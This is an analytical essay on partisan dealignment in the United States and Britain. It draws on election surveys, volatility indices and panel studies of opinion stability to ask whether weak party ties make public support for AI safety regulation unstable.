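# Party ties and the stability of public support for AI safety regulation

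## The argument that weak party ties make opinion unstable

Party identification is a lasting sense of belonging to a political party, as distinct from voting for it once. It is central to the study of elections because people who have it tend to vote the same way year after year. It has weakened in the United States and the United Kingdom since the 1960s. Political scientists call this partisan dealignment, which means a long-run fall in the number of voters who identify with a party or in the strength of their identification.

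Large majorities in both countries now tell pollsters they want government to regulate artificial intelligence, but few people connect that view to a party. One argument is that this makes the support fragile. Voters without party ties are thought to follow the issues and events of the moment, so their views on AI policy may change from one election to the next. That conclusion depends on what weak party ties make unstable.

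AI safety regulation places legal duties on the developers of advanced AI that are meant to prevent serious harm, such as a duty to test a system before releasing it. Limits on data centers, the large computing sites where AI systems run, are a different policy and mostly concern land, electricity, water and noise. A voter can oppose a data center near home and have no opinion about testing, so a change in opinion on data centers is poor evidence of a change in opinion on safety rules.

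### The inference, step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. Party identification keeps people's votes steady from one election to the next. (A claim about votes.)
2. Party identification has weakened. (A claim about party ties.)
3. Voters without it rely more on issues and recent events when they choose whom to vote for. (A claim about votes.)
4. AI regulation has no settled party home: neither side has made it a cause that its supporters recognize as theirs. (A claim about the parties.)
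5. So public support for AI regulation should swing between elections. (A claim about policy opinions.)

Step 1 comes from the Michigan model, which University of Michigan researchers built from surveys of American voters in the 1950s and presented in *The American Voter* (1960). In this model, people acquire a party attachment early in life, largely from their families, and it then shapes how they see political events. Dalton (2004), in *Partisan Mobilization, Cognitive Mobilization and the Changing American Electorate*, stresses how useful this attachment was to a public with little schooling and little political news. People who could not follow an argument about policy could still use their party's position as a guide.

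The model also includes short-term factors, such as candidates, events, the economy and current issues, whose influence on the vote changes between elections. Repass, in *Short-Term Forces*, compares candidates and issues to a wind that can bend party identifiers away from their usual side. When the wind drops, the electorate returns to its "normal vote", the result that party identification alone would produce. Most of the argument's appeal comes from this picture, in which a voter with no party has no usual side to return to.

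The weakening of party ties in step 2 is well documented, although Dalton notes that some analysts doubt that it is important or even real. Step 3 needs more care because it combines two claims, that unattached voters switch more and that they do so because issues and events influence them more.

There is good evidence that people without a party switch their votes more often. Dalton sorted Americans by whether they had a party and by an index of education and interest in public affairs. Among the more educated and interested, 20 percent of those without a party reported switching their presidential vote between adjacent elections from 1992 to 2000, against 9 percent of those with one. Among the less educated and interested, the figures were 27 and 14 percent.

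Talking about policy went with education and interest in politics, and having a party made almost no difference. In 2000, interviewers asked people what they liked and disliked about Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president. Among educated and interested people, 56 percent of those without a party and 57 percent of those with one mentioned policy. Among less educated and interested people, the shares were 25 and 27 percent. The two educated and interested groups differed more in how much party counted in their preference between Gore and George W. Bush. Dalton estimated that party had a weight of 7.5 for those without a party and 12.0 for those with one, while the weights for policy were close, at 8.5 and 9.4.

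British panel data point the same way. Dassonneville (2016), in *Volatile Voters, Short-Term Choices?*, followed voters through three periods between 1992 and 2010 and called the existing evidence that volatility is a sign of short-term voting "relatively weak". Short-term factors, especially the economy, mattered more among people who changed their vote than among those who didn't. But switching grew mainly because long-term factors weakened, and Dassonneville concludes that short-term factors gained in relative rather than absolute terms. Some definitions of dealignment rule out such a finding because they already include step 3. A Lumen Learning course text, for example, says dealignment occurs when party loyalty declines and voters base their decisions on short-term factors.

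The British Election Study's *Explaining Voter Volatility* (2019) argues that large recent events have more effect on an electorate with loose party ties. It defines an electoral shock as an abrupt, unanticipated change that even people with no interest in politics notice and that can alter how voters see the parties. Its five examples include the 2008 financial crisis and the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. It finds that unattached voters change their vote more easily when a shock comes. This is the best support for step 3, though it again concerns votes.

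### The jump from votes to opinions

In steps 1 to 4, people's opinions of policy appear only in the conclusion. The effects that researchers usually attribute to dealignment also concern voting and campaign work rather than policy opinions. Across the democracies covered in *The Consequences of Partisan Dealignment* (2002), more voters were deciding late, more were splitting their ballots between parties where the rules allowed it, and fewer were working for parties in campaigns.

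To reach step 5, the argument also needs the premise that party ties steady policy opinions as well as votes. The Michigan model supplies it. According to the summary of *The American Voter* on adambrown.info, a site of reading notes, people become attached to a party and then adopt its positions because they like the party. Someone without a party would lack this source of opinions, so their opinions might drift.

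This premise is hard to reconcile with step 4. A party can steady its supporters' views on AI only if it has a view for them to adopt. If neither party has one, a lifelong Democrat or Conservative gets no more guidance on AI than an independent does, and opinion would be as unstable in a country full of loyal partisans as in one with hardly any. The instability would then come from the newness of the issue and the parties' silence on it, not from dealignment. If the parties did start to take positions, the people with the strongest ties would have the most reason to change their minds.

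Issue voting, which means choosing a party or candidate because of their position or record on a particular issue, raises a second difficulty. Meier and Campbell's *Issue Voting* (1979) lists six conditions for it. The candidates must take different positions, the issue must be salient to the voter, the voter must have a position on it and perceive the candidates' positions accurately, and the resulting judgment must agree with how the voter intends to vote and have come before that intention. If step 4 is true of AI, the first condition fails, and nobody can vote on AI however much they care about it. The last condition matters as well, because an issue voter who leaves a party over AI does so when their opinion has stayed the same and the party has fallen short of it, so the changed vote is a sign of a settled opinion.

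Recent British voting shows that people can switch parties without changing their underlying views. The political scientist Philip Cowley reports that people who switched parties in 2024 were roughly two and a half times more likely to move within the blocs that match attitudes to Brexit than between them. Of those who had voted in 2016 to stay in the European Union, 84 percent backed a left-liberal party in 2024, though many had changed party.

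### Net and gross change

Electoral volatility is change in votes between two elections, and there are two ways of counting it. Net volatility compares the parties' totals. Gross volatility counts every voter who switched. The standard measure of net volatility is the index that Pedersen (1979), in *The Dynamics of European Party Systems*, applied to thirteen countries. Where p(i, t) is the percentage of the vote that party i won at election t, the index is

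V(t) = ½ × Σ | p(i, t) − p(i, t − 1) |

with the sum running over all parties. The halving is there because each point that one party loses is a point that another gains, and the sum counts it twice. The index runs from 0, when every party repeats its previous share, to 100, when parties that won nothing last time take every vote. For the 103 elections that Pedersen studied, from 1948 to 1977, the mean was 8.1.

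Suppose 100 voters are split evenly between parties A and B. If 20 of A's voters switch to B at the next election and 20 of B's switch to A, each party still has 50. The index, which measures net volatility, is ½ × (0 + 0) = 0, but gross volatility is 40 percent because 40 of the 100 voters changed sides. If only A's 20 voters switch, A falls to 30 and B rises to 70. The index is then ½ × (20 + 20) = 20, and gross volatility is also 20 percent. Net volatility is higher in this second case even though half as many people switched.

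In real elections, net volatility can stay about the same while more voters switch parties. The British Election Study found that net volatility in Britain was similar in 1966 and 2001, but voters were twice as likely to switch parties in 2001. In Belgium, according to the European survey data used in *Putting electoral competition where it belongs*, net volatility was between 8 and 10 percent in both 1999 and 2009, while the share of switchers rose from 10 to 25 percent. The index also depends on judgments about whether a party that has split, merged or changed its name counts as new. *The Volatility of Volatility* (Casal Bértoa, Deegan-Krause and Haughton, 2016) compared thirteen sets of scores for Central Europe and found that those for Poland's first electoral period ranged from 19.4 to 47.4.

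The same arithmetic applies to opinions. If 20 people in 100 stop supporting AI regulation and 20 others start, a poll will show no change. A series of polls with fresh samples therefore cannot measure opinion stability, meaning how consistently the same people give the same answer when asked again. Measuring it requires a panel, a survey that returns to the same respondents. These individual changes may not matter much, though, to a legislator who only wants to know how many people favor a bill.

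Weak party ties also allow voters to change their minds, but something else has to prompt the change. *Putting electoral competition where it belongs* measures voters' "availability", or how close they come to liking several parties equally. The French electorate of 1999 and the Dutch electorate of 2014 scored almost the same, yet about 15 percent of French voters intended to switch parties, compared with 40 percent of Dutch voters. Weakly held opinions on AI could likewise stay the same for years if no event or campaign pushed against them.

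### What could be unstable

"Unstable support" can mean that any of four things is unstable. The level of support is the share of people who favor regulation. Salience is how important people think the issue is compared with others, whatever their view on it. The party gap is the difference in support between followers of rival parties. The effect on votes is the number of people who choose a different party or candidate because of AI.

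Any of these can change while the others stay the same. In Scotland, for example, a voter's position on independence mattered more after the 2014 referendum than before it, according to the British Election Study, and people who had voted Yes to independence were no longer willing to support Labour, which wanted to keep the union. In the 2015 general election, 90 percent of Yes voters chose the Scottish National Party. Those votes could shift without anyone changing their mind about independence, because the issue had come to matter more. The study lists three ways that shocks shape public attitudes: they change how competent a party looks, how salient an issue is, and where people think the parties stand. The list does not include changes in people's opinions of the policy itself. Shocks may still change those opinions, but a theory of electoral shocks can't substitute for evidence about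 policy opinions.

### Three rival predictions

One prediction is that opinion will swing with events. The best support for this comes from Philip Converse, who co-wrote *The American Voter* and in 1970 named highly unstable political views "non-attitudes" (Wikipedia, *Philip Converse*). Views on AI safety seem likely to fit that description, because the subject is technical, most people have never had to decide anything about it, and no party has told them what to think. A respondent who says yes to regulation may be reacting to last week's news and might answer differently in another week. On its own, this instability would produce only noise, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out, as in the example of the 100 voters. For the level of support to swing, something must push many people the same way at once. A disaster might raise support, while visible benefits from AI or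 fear of falling behind a rival country might lower it. If the argument is right, people without a party should change their views the most.

Another prediction is that the parties will take opposing sides and opinion will divide along party lines. On this view, people agree now only because politicians have not yet made the issue partisan. Once party leaders take opposing positions, their supporters have a party cue (information about where the party stands) and can form a view without learning more about AI. Suppose two parties of equal size each have 70 percent of their followers in favor of regulation. If support rises to 85 percent in one party and falls to 55 percent in the other, overall support is still 70 percent, but the gap between the parties has grown from zero to 30 points. Under this prediction, the strongest identifiers change their views most, and dealignment limits the division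 because it leaves fewer people with a party to follow.

The remaining possibility is that support stays broad and steady but ranks low among people's priorities. Someone without a party or much knowledge of the technology can still have a firm view about AI by applying a belief they already have, such as that companies should have to test dangerous products before selling them. Such beliefs may be much older than the debate over AI and may last without a party's influence. Low priority would protect the support, since politicians seldom spend effort attacking a popular position that decides no votes, but it would also make the support easy to ignore.

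| Prediction | Level of support | Salience | Party gap | Effect on votes | Who changes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion swings with events | Rises and falls after shocks | Jumps after shocks, then fades | Small | Depends on how close a shock falls to an election | People without a party |
| Parties take sides | May hardly change | Rises as parties argue | Widens | Limited, if people fit their opinion to their party | Strong identifiers |
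| Broad, steady, low priority | Steady | Low | Small | Little | No group stands out |

Only the prediction that opinion swings with events matches step 5. Distinguishing it from the other predictions requires polls from before and after a shock, with separate results for partisans and independents. Steady support and eventual division are the hardest to tell apart, because they look identical until a party leader takes a clear side.

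## Election surveys: how far voters in the US and UK have left their parties

University of Michigan researchers began the series now called the American National Election Studies (ANES) in 1952, and the British Election Study followed in 1964. Interviewers for both ask people which party they think of themselves as belonging to, regardless of whether or how they voted at the last election. By this measure, both countries have fewer committed party supporters than in the early 1960s. But British voters switched parties in 2024 at the highest rate in the series, while Americans in the 2010s were switching less than ever before.

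### Britain: weaker attachment and more switching

British interviewers ask people who name a party whether they are very strong, fairly strong or not very strong supporters of it. In *Partisan Dealignment in Britain 1964–1974*, Crewe, Särlvik and Alt (1977) used the answers to distinguish a fall in the number of people who identify with a party ("abandonment") from a fall in the strength of their attachment ("weakening").

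The weakening has continued for fifty years. According to Philip Cowley's figures in *The professor will see you now*, published in The House, 40 percent of people identified very strongly with Labour or the Conservatives in 1964. That share was below 10 percent by 2005 and 7 percent in 2024. The share identifying very strongly with any party fell from 43 to 13 percent, so the share for smaller parties rose from about 3 percent to about 6. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party that campaigns against immigration, were as attached to it in 2024 as people in the 1960s were to their parties, so strong ties can still form.

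The age gap in party attachment narrowed early. In 1970, attachment was on average 0.33 points stronger among people aged 42 to 49 than among those aged 26 to 33, as the Michigan model predicts if party ties strengthen over time. At both 1974 elections, the difference was only 0.13.

Crewe and colleagues also looked at policy opinions, mostly about trade unions. Between the 1970 and February 1974 elections, some Labour identifiers dropped their party's position and a similar number adopted it. Many others disagreed with the party at both elections, and a high proportion of them weakened or gave up their identification with it.

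If party ties steady opinions, very strong Labour identifiers should have changed their views less than weaker ones over the decade, but Crewe and colleagues found no significant difference in the same study. This result covers only one party in one decade, and the study's trends come from a fresh sample at each election, so people who left Labour dropped out of the comparison.

A policy issue can loosen party ties. In June 1975 Britain held a referendum on staying in the European Common Market, and Labour politicians campaigned on both sides. Between October 1974 and the referendum, the share of Labour identifiers who called themselves very strong fell from 35 to 26 percent. Among Conservatives, whose politicians mostly agreed, it stayed at 25 percent. Attachment usually weakens between general elections, so the referendum may explain only part of Labour's fall.

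Votes have become less steady too. More than 40 percent of voters in the British Election Study's panel chose a different party in 2024 than in 2019. In *The Brexit realignment amid electoral volatility*, Griffiths, Perrett and colleagues (2025) treat this figure as provisional because the panel overestimates turnout and the face-to-face survey has yet to confirm it. The election results are more certain. The Electoral Reform Society found that the parties' votes shifted more than at any election since 1931, according to *2024 general election was ‘historically disproportional and volatile’, says new report* (2024). Labour and the Conservatives together won 57.4 percent of the vote, their lowest share since all adults gained the vote.

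### Most British switchers stay on one side

Griffiths and colleagues found considerable order in this switching. They grouped the parties by where voters place them on income redistribution, immigration and European integration. The Conservatives and Reform UK form a right-conservative bloc, and Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish and Welsh nationalists form a left-liberal one.

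| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave supporters who voted for the right-conservative bloc | 85% | 70% |
| Remain supporters who voted for the left-liberal bloc | 87% | 84% |
| Voters who switched party within a bloc | About 10% | Over 25% |
| Voters who switched between blocs | 11–13% | 11–13% |

"Leave" and "Remain" here mean the side people took on Brexit in 2019. Cowley's summary mistakenly describes these groups by their 2016 referendum vote. Almost all of the rise in switching took place inside the blocs. If voters in England who left their party had instead picked one of the other four main parties at random, three in four Conservative switchers would have moved to the left-liberal bloc, and half of Labour switchers would have moved to the right.

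Support for a single party could change greatly while support for its bloc held steady. Among Leave supporters, about 30 percent backed the Conservatives at the 2019 European elections and 80 percent did at the general election later that year. Most of those who left the Conservatives and returned had supported another right-wing party in between. Zain Mohyuddin argues in PoliticsHome's *Why is the British electorate so volatile?* that some voters also switch parties more readily because no party matches their mix of economic and cultural views.

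The blocs also outlasted Brexit, the issue that had made them more distinct. Brexit stopped being a leading concern for voters after Britain left the European Union in early 2020, but age and education, which had divided Leave from Remain, predicted which bloc people chose in 2024 better than they had before the referendum. The electoral map also changed little from 2019, according to The Political Quarterly. According to the Nuffield Politics Research Centre, voters continue to spread across more of the smaller parties but tend to move between parties of similar outlook.

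All this is indirect evidence about opinions, because it comes from votes. Of the 2019 Leave supporters who crossed blocs to back a left-liberal party in 2024, 21 percent had turned against Brexit and 19 percent had become undecided, but most still supported it.

Scotland is a clearer case of voters changing their opinions when two big issues pulled them toward rival parties. No major party offered both Scottish independence and Brexit. Of the people who wanted both in 2015, 43 percent had stopped supporting independence by 2017, and another 16 percent had switched to Remain.

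AI regulation would have a much weaker pull on voters. In the 2024 survey, 28 percent of respondents could not say where Labour stood on redistribution, which has been central to British politics for a century, and 43 percent could not say where Reform UK stood. Voters are probably even less likely to know any party's position on testing AI models. Someone who moves from the Conservatives to Reform UK, or from Labour to the Greens, therefore has little reason to change their view on AI.

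### The United States: more independents, depending on the question

ANES interviewers first ask respondents whether, generally speaking, they usually think of themselves as a Democrat, a Republican, an independent or something else. They then ask partisans whether their attachment is strong, and independents whether they feel closer to one of the parties. Independents who name a party are called "leaners", and those who name neither are called "pure independents". The table below uses figures from *The Myth of the Independent Voter* (Keith, Magleby and colleagues, 1992), with Democrats and Republicans combined.

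| Year | Strong identifiers | Weak identifiers | Leaners | Pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 36% | 39% | 17% | 6% |
| 1964 | 38% | 39% | 15% | 8% |
| 1978 | 23% | 37% | 24% | 14% |
| 1990 | 28% | 36% | 25% | 11% |

Between 1964 and 1978 the two kinds of independents together grew from less than a quarter of the public to more than a third, and leaners made up most of the increase. Strong identification then partly recovered.

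Among Black Americans, by contrast, the share who called themselves Democrats or Republicans rose from 60 percent in 1960 to 87 percent in 1968. A Democratic president had signed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate that year, had voted and campaigned against it. Keith and colleagues connect the rise to the parties' newly distinct images on civil rights and to the end of the barriers that had kept Black southerners from voting. Party ties can evidently grow quickly when parties take opposite sides on an issue people care about deeply.

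The polling company Gallup has a second long series, which traditionally asked how people considered themselves "as of today". *Partisan Dealignment and the Dynamics of Independence in the American Electorate, 1953–88* (1994) dates the jump in Gallup's independents to 1967. The quarterly figure ranged from 18 to 28 percent before then and from 25 to 35 percent afterwards. It rose and fell with the economy as well as with political events only after the jump. Part of the independence Gallup measures is therefore a passing mood. Gallup's figure averaged 16.6 points higher than the ANES figure for pure independents, although the two series tended to rise and fall together.

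Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that a record 45 percent of Americans called themselves independents in 2025, while 27 percent identified with each major party. Young adults account for some of the increase. In Generation Z, the youngest group of adults, 56 percent are independents, compared with 40 percent of Generation X in 1992, when its members were young.

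But most independents leaned toward a party when interviewers asked. Of the 45 percent of the public who were independents, 20 points leaned Democratic, 15 leaned Republican, and only 10 had no preference. Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*, from a survey in the first half of 2026, reports almost the same result, with 44 percent outside the parties and 10 percent who do not lean or would not answer, up from 7 percent in 2020. A poll result for "independents" on AI may therefore describe nearly half the country or a tenth of it, depending on whether it includes people who lean toward a party.

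### Do leaners have a party?

Keith and colleagues call American independents "largely closet Democrats and Republicans". If they are right, most of the rise in independence is a change in what people call themselves, and theories about a mass of uncommitted voters apply only to the small group who lean toward neither party. In an article for the University of Virginia's Center for Politics, Alan Abramowitz supported this view with figures from the 2008 presidential election. Among independents who leaned toward a party, 87 percent voted for that party, the same rate as among people who identified weakly with a party. Independents with no leaning were only 7 percent of voters.

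Fiorina, in *Independents*, objects that voters may say they lean toward a party because they have chosen its candidate. A woman with no lasting preference might like the Republican candidate one year and tell the interviewer that she feels closer to the Republicans. Four years later she might like the Democrat and say she feels closer to the Democrats. Her lean would match her vote both times, even though she is a swing voter. Researchers with a survey from only one election couldn't tell her apart from a hidden partisan.

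The 1964 election seems to fit Fiorina's account better. Many weak Republicans deserted Goldwater, and support for him was almost 20 percentage points higher among Republican leaners. This makes sense if some independents said they leaned Republican because they liked Goldwater. It would be strange if leaners were concealed partisans, since they would have been much more loyal than open ones.

Panels provide a better test. In four ANES panels, nearly 70 percent of strong partisans and a little under half of weak partisans gave the same answer about their party four years later. Only 38 percent of Republican leaners and 31 percent of Democratic leaners did so, close to the one-third of pure independents who did. This measure is strict, since it counts someone who moves from leaning Democratic to calling herself a Democrat as having changed. But leaners are also more likely to vote for third-party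 candidates. In 1980, 26 percent of Democratic leaners did so, compared with 8 percent of weak Democrats.

Nobody has settled how many Americans are truly independent. Fiorina puts the figure between 10 and 40 percent of eligible voters, and a reply to Abramowitz published by the Center for Politics puts it at about 25 percent. Keith and colleagues make the stronger case about any single election, while Fiorina's is stronger over several. The single-election case matters more for measuring the party gap on a policy at a given moment. Pew Research Center finds that independents who lean toward a party have political views much closer to that party's than to those of independents who lean the other way, so a poll that counts leaners as neutral will probably understate how far a policy divides the country.

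### Party became a stronger guide to American votes

If dealignment had freed American voters from their parties, party identification should have told researchers less and less about how people vote. Bartels (2000), in *Partisanship and Voting Behavior, 1952-1996*, found that the opposite had happened since the 1970s. For each presidential election, Bartels estimated how strongly each level of attachment pushed people toward their party's candidate, compared with pure independents, and then averaged the effects:

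partisan voting = (b₁ × s₁) + (b₂ × s₂) + (b₃ × s₃)

Here b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the effects for strong identifiers, weak identifiers and leaners, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are those groups' shares of voters. For 1952 the sum is (1.600 × 0.391) + (0.928 × 0.376) + (0.902 × 0.176) = 1.133. The measure falls if fewer voters identify with a party or if identification has less effect on those who do. It rose at every presidential election after 1972 and was almost 80 percent higher in 1996 than in 1972.

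The effects come from a probit model, which uses the normal curve to turn them into probabilities. In an election where pure independents split evenly, the 1972 effect for strong identifiers (1.221) would mean that about 89 percent of them voted for their party, and the 1996 effect (1.946) would mean that about 97 percent did.

Bartels also found that party identification fell mainly among nonvoters. The share of presidential voters who identified with a party was 77 percent in 1952 and 75 percent in 1996. The share of nonvoters who did was almost 15 points lower in 1996 than in the 1950s. Polls of all adults, including most polls on AI, therefore have a larger share of people without party ties than the electorate that politicians face.

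Bartels's method makes party look more powerful than it was because it leaves out people who voted for minor candidates, even in 1992, when the independent Ross Perot won 19 percent of the vote. By Fiorina's figures, Perot drew 36 percent of pure independents, so the omission removes many of the voters whose choices depended least on party. Bartels defends the omission by noting that Perot won no electoral votes and had lost most of his support by 1996.

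Later work extends the trend and removes some of the doubt about labels, because it follows votes from one election to the next. Smidt (2017), in *Polarization and the Decline of the American Floating Voter*, studied people who vote in two successive presidential elections and switch parties between them. Their share fell from a high of 15 percent to 5 percent, according to Good Authority's *The astonishing decline of the American swing voter* (2015). Smidt argues that the parties have moved so far apart that even people who ignore politics can see the difference. An inattentive American is now as likely to see important differences between the parties as a very attentive one was in 1960, and so has less reason to hesitate between them.

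Smidt found that pure independents had become as reliable in their party support as strong partisans of earlier eras. This complicates step 3 of the argument, which expects people without a party to follow events. Independents can still be less reliable than partisans of their own time, as they were in Dalton's data, but the whole electorate, including independents, had become less responsive to short-term factors.

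The difference between the US and Britain is large even after allowing for how the voters were counted. The American 5 percent is a share of all eligible voters, including those who stayed home, while the British 40 percent is a share of people who voted. Even if only half of eligible Americans had voted in both elections, the comparable US figure would be 10 percent.

### Loyal votes without warmer feelings

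Fiorina reports that since the 1980s, American partisans have come to dislike the other party more, while rating their own no more favorably. Political scientists call this negative partisanship, and it helps to explain how party identification can fall while party-line voting rises. People who think poorly of both parties may call themselves independents but still vote the same way every time if they think much worse of one party than the other.

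The number of parties probably affects how often voters switch. A British conservative who was tired of the Conservatives in 2024 could vote for Reform UK, and that switch would count as volatility. With no other large party of the right to turn to, an equally discontented American conservative would keep voting Republican.

Dislike also moves people who have not settled on a side. At the end of 2024, Gallup found Republicans ahead by four points, counting independents who lean toward a party. A year later Democrats led by eight, although their party's ratings were among the worst Gallup has recorded for it. Gallup attributes the change to independents who disapproved of President Trump. Because the parties are so evenly matched, small movements like this can decide who governs. The president's party lost the White House or a chamber of Congress in each of the six national elections up to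 2024. American governments can change often while most Americans vote as they did before, so a change of government is weak evidence that the public has changed its mind on a policy.

### Two processes under one name

Researchers can use the word "dealignment" for both countries because they have broadened its meaning. Federer-Shtayer (2012), in *Alignment, realignment and dealignment in multi-party systems*, traces it to a 1972 article on the United States by Inglehart and Hochstein, who used it to mean falling rates of identification with any party. Scholars who applied it to other democracies redefined it, sometimes in incompatible ways. Federer-Shtayer distinguishes a person's attachment to a party from the tie between a social group and the parties it supports. In Britain, attachment to parties has weakened since 2016, while age and education have become more closely tied to which bloc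 of parties people support. In the United States, many people have stopped identifying with a party but still habitually vote for it.

The British surveys support the claim that weaker party attachment goes with more switching between parties. They are much weaker evidence that policy opinions will swing too, because most switchers chose a party close to the one they had left. British AI policy could still be unstable if this switching changes which party governs, even with public opinion on AI unchanged.

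In American surveys, fewer people now call themselves Democrats or Republicans, but about nine in ten still identify with a party or lean toward one. If Republican and Democratic leaders took opposite sides on AI safety regulation, nearly everyone would have a party whose lead they could follow, and the record number of independents would do little to prevent public support from splitting along party lines.

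## Panel studies: unstable votes and unstable opinions

Panels can show directly whether policy opinions are as unstable as votes. Many respondents change their answers on policy even when little has happened to change their minds. Researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether these people lack real opinions or the questions measure their opinions badly. Panels also help explain why votes became less stable, which is a separate matter.

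### How weaker ties let events change votes

Dassonneville traced the growth in British switching mainly to weaker long-term influences on the vote. For example, a voter whose lasting ties favor Labour by 3 points would stay with the party if a bad economy under a Labour government counted against it by 2 points. If her ties were worth only 1 point, the same 2-point effect would make her switch. Dealignment can therefore increase switching even if voters pay no more attention to issues.

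Dassonneville (2023), in *Voters Under Pressure*, attributes vote switching to the social groups people belong to. Voters are "cross-pressured" when their groups lean toward different parties. A churchgoing trade unionist is the classic case, since in many countries churchgoers lean right and trade unionists lean left. Dassonneville argues that more voters are now in this position, so their group memberships constrain their choices less, and they decide later and switch more often.

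Dassonneville and Stiers found in *Electoral Volatility in Belgium (2009-2014)* that voters' political sophistication and disaffection added only modestly to an explanation of who switched.

### Shocks can last for years

According to the British Election Study, 13 percent of British voters switched parties in 1966, 43 percent in 2015 and 33 percent in 2017. Forty-nine percent did not choose the same party at all three elections from 2010 to 2017. Party ties weakened too gradually to fully explain these jumps. Small parties contributed because they struggle to keep their voters, and the study attributes much of the rest to five shocks: the rise in immigration after the European Union expanded in 2004, the 2008 financial crisis, the Liberal Democrats' decision to join a Conservative-led government in 2010, and the referendums on Scottish independence in 2014 and EU membership in 2016.

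Voters with loose party ties can return to the old parties as well as leave them, and the shocks pushed voters in both directions. Parties other than the largest three won a record share of the vote in 2015, but in 2017 the Conservatives and Labour together took 82 percent, their highest combined share since 1970.

Some of these "short-term factors" had effects that lasted for years. In 2015, voters still blamed Labour for the financial crisis. The Liberal Democrats kept only a quarter of their 2010 supporters at that year's election, and their time in coalition was still hurting them in 2017.

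Brexit shows how a steady opinion can lead people to change their vote. After the 2016 referendum, the Conservatives committed to leaving the European Union, and in 2017 they lost 31 percent of their supporters who had voted Remain. More than half of the people who had voted in 2015 for UKIP, a party founded to take Britain out of the EU, switched to the Conservatives. Many of these voters changed party to match the view of membership they had expressed in the referendum a year earlier.

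If an AI system shut down hospitals, the event would probably be sudden and noticeable enough to be an electoral shock. Whether it also changed how voters saw the parties would depend on what the parties had done. If one party had blocked a law on AI testing, voters might blame that party. If both had ignored the subject, the disaster could change many people's opinions of regulation without changing many votes.

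### Answers that change as if at random

The classic evidence that policy opinions are unstable comes from Philip Converse's 1964 essay, which used an American panel interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Party identification was much steadier than any of the policy opinions.

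Converse also found that people's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their answers from 1958 did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse inferred that the public divides into a hard core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answer as if at random, and whose answers are therefore no more alike after two years than after four.

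If 30 people in every 100 had a fixed opinion and the other 70 tossed a coin each time they were asked, the 30 would always repeat their answer and half of the 70 would repeat theirs by chance. In total, 65 in 100 would take the same side twice, which matches Converse's figure of 13 in 20. But 35 of those 65 would look consistent only because their coin landed the same way both times.

This division of the public almost perfectly fitted the question with the least stable answers, which asked how far government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Other questions fitted less well, which Converse attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds. AI safety regulation also concerns what government should require of private companies, so opinions about it may be unstable too. But the 1950s question was abstract, and people may answer more consistently when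 asked whether companies must test a dangerous product.

### The case for measurement error

Many researchers rejected Converse's conclusion. Achen (1975) argued that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague questions and answer choices rather than from the people answering. Someone with a settled view that government should do "a bit more" may choose 4 on a seven-point scale in one interview and 5 in the next because neither number fits exactly. Researchers call this measurement error, and they can estimate its size by interviewing the same people three times.

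The calculation uses correlations, which run from 0 when answers in one interview do not help to predict those in another to 1 when they predict them perfectly. (Negative values are possible but rare here.) Call the correlations between interviews r₁₂, r₂₃ and r₁₃, and suppose they are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences in opinion. If it is the same each time, errors are unrelated between interviews, and opinions at the third interview depend on earlier ones only through the second, then

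reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃ = (0.50 × 0.50) / 0.45 ≈ 0.56

true stability between adjacent interviews = r₁₂ / reliability = 0.50 / 0.556 = 0.90

If every inconsistency were a change of mind, a correlation of 0.50 across each gap between interviews would shrink to 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 across both gaps. The actual figure is 0.45. Most of the inconsistency appears at the first repeat interview and hardly grows afterwards, which is the pattern noise would produce. By this method, Converse's finding that older answers predicted as well as newer ones would give a true stability of 1.

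Averaging several questions on the same subject also reduces error, since a slip upward on one question tends to offset a slip downward on another. For five equally good questions, the standard formula gives

reliability of the average = (5 × 0.556) / (1 + 4 × 0.556) ≈ 0.86

The correlation between adjacent interviews should then rise from 0.50 to about 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.78. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder applied this idea to American surveys in 2008 and concluded that most of the public has stable opinions in broad areas of policy, so a single poll question could make people's opinions look much less stable than they are.

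### Two publics with the same numbers

*The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney 2019) focuses on a weakness in these calculations. Averaging removes random variation whether it comes from a vague question or from a person with no opinion. The same correlations can therefore come from a public whose opinions are poorly measured or from one in which many people have no opinion.

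Real opinions change equally slowly in two hypothetical publics. In the first, everyone has an opinion, and the questions measure it with a reliability of 0.56. In the second, 56 percent of people have opinions and report them exactly, while the other 44 percent guess at every question.

| | Everyone has an opinion, measured badly | 56% have opinions, 44% guess |
|---|---|---|
| One question, adjacent interviews | 0.50 | 0.50 |
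| One question, first and third interviews | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average of five questions, adjacent interviews | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| The same average, among people who guess | No such people | 0 |

Averaging raises the overall correlation in the second public even though the guessers still have no opinions. Their high and low answers cancel out, so their averages bunch in the middle of the scale, where they have less influence on the correlation.

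Researchers can tell these publics apart only by finding the people likely to be guessing and examining them separately. For years they used tests of general political knowledge to do this, with mixed results. Some studies found that well-informed people's answers were hardly more stable than other people's, which supported measurement error as the explanation. But politicians and other elites were much more consistent than the public on identical questions, and answers to a single question about party identification were as stable as averages of 25 policy questions. Measurement error alone can't easily explain either result.

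### Knowing where the parties stand

Instead of general knowledge, Freeder, Lenz and Turney measured whether people knew the parties' positions on an issue. To count as knowing, a person had to place the more liberal party or candidate to the left of the conservative one in both interviews. People who said "don't know" or saw no difference did not qualify. The researchers then combined several policy questions into one scale and calculated how stable people's scores were.

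| Panel | Stability if no positions correct | Stability if all positions correct | Share with all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1972–76 (four economic questions) | 0.36 | 0.88 | 8% |
| US, 1992–96 (five questions on various policies) | 0.42 | 0.86 | 19% |
| Britain, 1992–97 (four economic questions) | 0.23 | 0.76 | 40% |
| Britain, 1997–2001 (four economic questions) | 0.32 | 0.76 | 24% |

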